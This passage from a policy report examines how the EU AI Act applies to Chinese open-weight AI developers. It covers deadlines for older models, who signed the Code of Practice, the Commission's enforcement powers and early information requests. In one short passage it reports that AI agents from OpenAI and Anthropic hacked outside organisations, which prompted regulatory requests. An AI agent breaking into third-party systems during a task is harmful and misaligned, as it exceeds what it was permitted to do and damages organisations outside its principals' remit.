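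The rule also affects the deadline. Older models have a grace period until August 2027, and the European Commission applies it throughout their lifecycle. DeepSeek released V3.1 on 21 August 2025, nearly three weeks after the duties began, but built it by training V3 further on about 840 billion tokens. If V3 was already on the EU market, V3.1 probably has until 2027 as well. The Commission accepts this in its list of questions, saying the transitional period may still cover "a ‘release’ happening now". It chose the rule for legal certainty, because it could find no good boundary between a minor update and a new model.

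Kimi K2.5 is hard to classify under the rule. Its second round of training was about as large as the first and added the ability to handle images. If that round continued the development of K2, which came out in July 2025, K2.5 shares K2's deadline. If it was a separate large pre-training run, K2.5 is a new model and has had to comply since its release. The Commission's wording favours the first reading, because it treats every version descended from the same run as one model. But the Commission also warns that classifying a release may require technical details that developers don't publish.

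The rule can also work against a developer, because compute accumulates over the model's life. A series of updates could push an old model past 10^25 FLOP even if no single training run came near it. A model with as many active parameters as K2.5 would reach 10^25 FLOP after training on about 52 trillion tokens in total.

For models that have until 2027 to comply, the Commission does not require developers to retrain the model or remove past data where that is impossible. They also do not have to reconstruct records that no longer exist or would be disproportionately hard to retrieve. They must disclose and justify such gaps in their copyright policy and training-content summary, which even open-source providers have to produce.

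## Who signed the Code of Practice and how the AI Office has enforced the rules

The Commission's guidelines explain who has to comply with the Act. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, gives providers a way to do so. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, with more than 1,400 participants from industry, academia, civil society and other groups. The Commission says the Code is voluntary and adds no duties to those in the Act. The Commission and the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives, have confirmed that following the Code is an adequate way to show compliance.

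### The three chapters and who signed them

The Transparency chapter includes a form for the technical documentation that the Act requires. The Copyright chapter explains how providers can meet their duty to have a copyright policy. The Safety and Security chapter sets out practices for managing systemic risk, so it is relevant only to providers of models with systemic risk.

Most of the Code would be of little use to a Chinese developer whose models all qualify for the open-source exemption. Such a developer only has to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, and the Code helps only with the policy.

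In September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed all three chapters. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with European developers such as Mistral AI, Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs. Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Tencent and other well-known Chinese developers were not on the list. The list had not grown since 1 August 2025, when Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) counted 26 early signatories. Companies can join or withdraw at any time.

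The best-known refusal came from Meta, which develops the Llama models. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainties and went beyond the Act, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Meta had still not signed a year later. No Chinese developer is known to have explained why it has not signed. Mistral publishes model weights and signed the Code, so publishing weights does not in itself prevent a developer from signing.

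The Commission has a second code of practice, on the transparency of AI-generated content, which covers marking and labelling AI output such as deepfakes. More than 180 organisations had signed it by early August 2026. Signing one code does not affect a company's position under the other.

### What a signature changes

The European Commission (2025) explains in its guidelines that, for signatories, it focuses its enforcement on whether they follow the Code. When it sets a fine, it may also treat commitments that the company has carried out under the Code as a mitigating factor.

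The AI Office also gave signatories a year, from August 2025, in which it would treat gaps in their implementation as good-faith delays and help to close them. That benefit has largely expired, and a Chinese developer that signed now would have missed the lenient period.

Providers that don't sign the Code must show compliance by other adequate means and report their measures to the AI Office. The European Commission suggests a gap analysis comparing their measures with those in the Code. It also warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office knows less about how they comply.

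These consequences are mostly extra correspondence, so they put little pressure on a company that doesn't intend to answer. Signing could also weaken a developer's legal position. The Commission invited providers "with existing or planned operations in the EU market" to sign, and a company that accepted would struggle to argue, as DeepSeek did to the Italian data protection authority, that it had never entered the market.

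In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Christoph (2026) argued that the AI Office would encourage more companies to sign if it visibly applied the difference in treatment. His example was Meta, which has far more to lose in Europe than DeepSeek.

### The Commission's powers

The Act gives the Commission four main powers over providers of general-purpose models:

1. Under Article 91, it can demand documents and information.
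2. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the information it has is insufficient or the scientific panel warns of a systemic risk. It can require access through a programming interface or other technical means, including access to source code.
3. Under Article 93, it can require a provider to meet its duties or reduce a risk. It can also require the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it.
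4. Under Article 101, it can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission doesn't have to go through the first three before imposing a fine. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* lists four grounds: breaching the Act, failing to answer a request properly, disobeying a required measure and refusing access to a model. The provider must have acted intentionally or negligently. Article 101 sets the same maximum for all four grounds, although Christoph gives a lower one, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for ignored requests and refused access.

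The maximum fine for a company with a turnover below €500 million is €15 million. For Alibaba, whose annual revenue is close to a trillion yuan, it would be more than €3 billion if the whole group's turnover counts.

A regulation in force since 10 August 2026 adds procedural rules for enforcement. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, these rules cover how providers give access to a model, how the Commission selects experts, and how a company facing a fine can see the case file and respond to preliminary findings.

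The European Commission calls technical dialogues with providers its "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, and says the AI Office may use its formal powers if the dialogues are not enough. The dialogues it describes are with providers of the most advanced models. Whether any Chinese developer has taken part is not public.

The Commission made its most forceful public statement on 11 September 2026, after a journalist at its daily briefing asked about incidents involving OpenAI's agents. Thomas Regnier, the spokesperson who had answered the first questions about DeepSeek, said that "in extreme cases" the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), which quotes the remark from the news agency AFP, says it was new for the Commission to mention recall publicly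 in connection with specific incidents. Article 93 already gave the Commission this power. Regnier was also talking about companies that run their flagship models on servers they control, so they can switch a model off.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, described them to Euractiv two days later. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the requests covered two subjects.

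The Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevented people or an AI from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitored a model's use after release. An open-weight developer could answer the last question only for use through its own app and API.

More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. Virkkunen said the Commission had chosen developers that had not published the training-content summary or had not answered informal inquiries about copyright. Cornelißen, citing the news service Agence Europe, reported that Regnier also described two sets of requests, and that they went mainly to companies not yet in informal contact with the AI Office.

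The Commission did not publish the recipients' names, and no known report identifies a Chinese company among them. Some Chinese companies could well have met the selection criteria, because open-source developers still have to publish the summary and a company with no European office may be more likely to leave an informal letter unanswered. MLex's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* also described the recipients as companies "worldwide".

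However, American and European companies alone could fill a list of that length. Euractiv had earlier reported that many developers published only cursory information about their training data, or none. The older Chinese models have until August 2027 to comply, so a missing summary was not yet a breach for them.

Mätzler wrote in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests were broader than their title, "Simple request for information", suggests. He said the AI Office now expected providers to have checked whether their models were in scope, prepared their documents and appointed a representative. His firm acts as a representative for model providers, so he saw the process first-hand but also has a commercial interest in companies appointing representatives.

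If a company doesn't reply, the Commission can send a second request. Euractiv reports that the company then risks a fine. The Commission has not announced a fine against any recipient.

The Commission has been more open about OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), Virkkunen said in October 2026 that the AI Office had sent both companies information requests after their agents hacked outside organisations, and Euronews reported that the office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month.

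### Enforcing the Act against a developer with no presence in the EU

On paper, the powers apply wherever a provider has its headquarters, as Stan noted when they took effect. They are hardest to use against a developer in China that has no office or assets in the EU and, because of the open-source exemption, no representative there.

The Commission can write to such a company, but it can compel a reply only by threatening a fine. Developers like DeepSeek publish technical reports, so some of what the Commission would ask for is already public. But they usually don't publish details of their training data, which a copyright inquiry needs.

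Open-weight models are easier to evaluate than closed ones because the AI Office can test them without the developer's help, as the Joint Research Centre already does. Such tests can show what a model can do, but very little about what the developer trained it on or which checks it made before release.

An order to restrict or withdraw the model would depend on the developer's cooperation. The developer could delete the weights from its Hugging Face page, block European visitors or change the licence for later versions, but it could also ignore the order. Even if it obeyed, other people's copies would remain online.

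A recall would achieve even less. The Act defines recall of an AI system as a measure aimed at having it returned, taken out of service or disabled. A developer can't do any of those things to files on other people's computers, and often doesn't know who has them. Evidence from the United States suggests governments would struggle to find them too. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reported in November that American companies already used Chinese open-weight models widely, but that much of this use was hard to track.

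In January 2025, Christakis asked whether DeepSeek would pay a fine. Under the EU treaties, the Commission can enforce a fine through member states' courts, but this helps only if the company has money or property in the EU. A Chinese court would be unlikely to collect it.

This objection is much weaker for Alibaba, which sells cloud computing in Europe and owns the marketplace AliExpress. Alibaba has much more business to lose there than a developer that only offers free downloads. The Commission also has experience of pursuing a company in the group, because it has already opened proceedings against AliExpress under the Digital Services Act.

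### Market restrictions, hosts and business customers

If a company doesn't pay its fines, the EU may still be able to restrict its access to the European market. The Commission lists restriction, withdrawal and recall among its powers, but it is not known to have explained how they would work for a Chinese developer or for weights already online. The threat is credible for a company's app and paid API, which need a continuing connection to European users, but much weaker for the weights.

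The Commission could also put pressure on the companies that host the files, such as Hugging Face and the large cloud providers, which have business in Europe and reasons to stay on good terms with Brussels. This is an inference from how the models reach users, and no Commission official is known to have proposed it. The AI Act offers little legal basis for it, because Article 93 orders go to the provider, and a repository like Hugging Face is not the provider of the models it hosts. The Commission could ask a host to remove a model, and the host might well agree, but it could not order the removal under Article 93 alone. Removing a model from the main repositories would make it harder to find but would not affect existing copies.

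Enforcing the rules against business customers is more promising. If the developer has clearly excluded the EU, the AI Office can instead pursue a company that builds the model into a product sold there. The law firm BCLP described this rule in *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline*. But a developer that ignores the Act remains the provider, and its customers do not take over its duties.

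European companies can still put pressure on a developer that ignores the Act. Those that build on its model can report suspected breaches to the AI Office through a channel that opened in August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Large companies may also avoid a model whose developer is in open dispute with the regulator, which would hurt a developer hoping to sell them paid services.

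This pressure depends on customers knowing which model they are using. Hodge (2026), in *Fears grow over companies’ use of cheaper, potentially dangerous Chinese AI*, reported that regulators worry companies may be unwittingly relying on Chinese AI contained in "open-source" software.

### Staff and pace

Before enforcement began, critics doubted that the AI Office had enough people. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the unit that would use the new powers had 36 people. A Commission official told Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, that the whole office had 145 staff in six teams, with 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for enforcement, but they depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

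Christoph also considered the office too small, and cited a recommendation from the think tank Pour Demain that at least 160 people should supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission can get outside help, including from the 60 experts on its scientific panel and a lead scientific adviser appointed in 2026.

Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organisation that campaigned for early use of the powers, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". She wanted the AI Office to focus its few enforcement staff on the small number of companies with the most capable models. That would probably make most Chinese open-weight developers a low priority, especially while their models stay below the compute threshold and the Commission does not designate any of them.

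Four months after enforcement began, the Commission had sent requests but had not announced a fine or an order to restrict a model. That is not unusually slow for the Commission. Christoph compares it with the Digital Services Act, under which the Commission opened its first case within months but imposed no fines in the first year. The Commission can also cite its stated preference for dialogue, though dialogue works better with companies like OpenAI, which already talk to the AI Office, than with a developer that doesn't reply.
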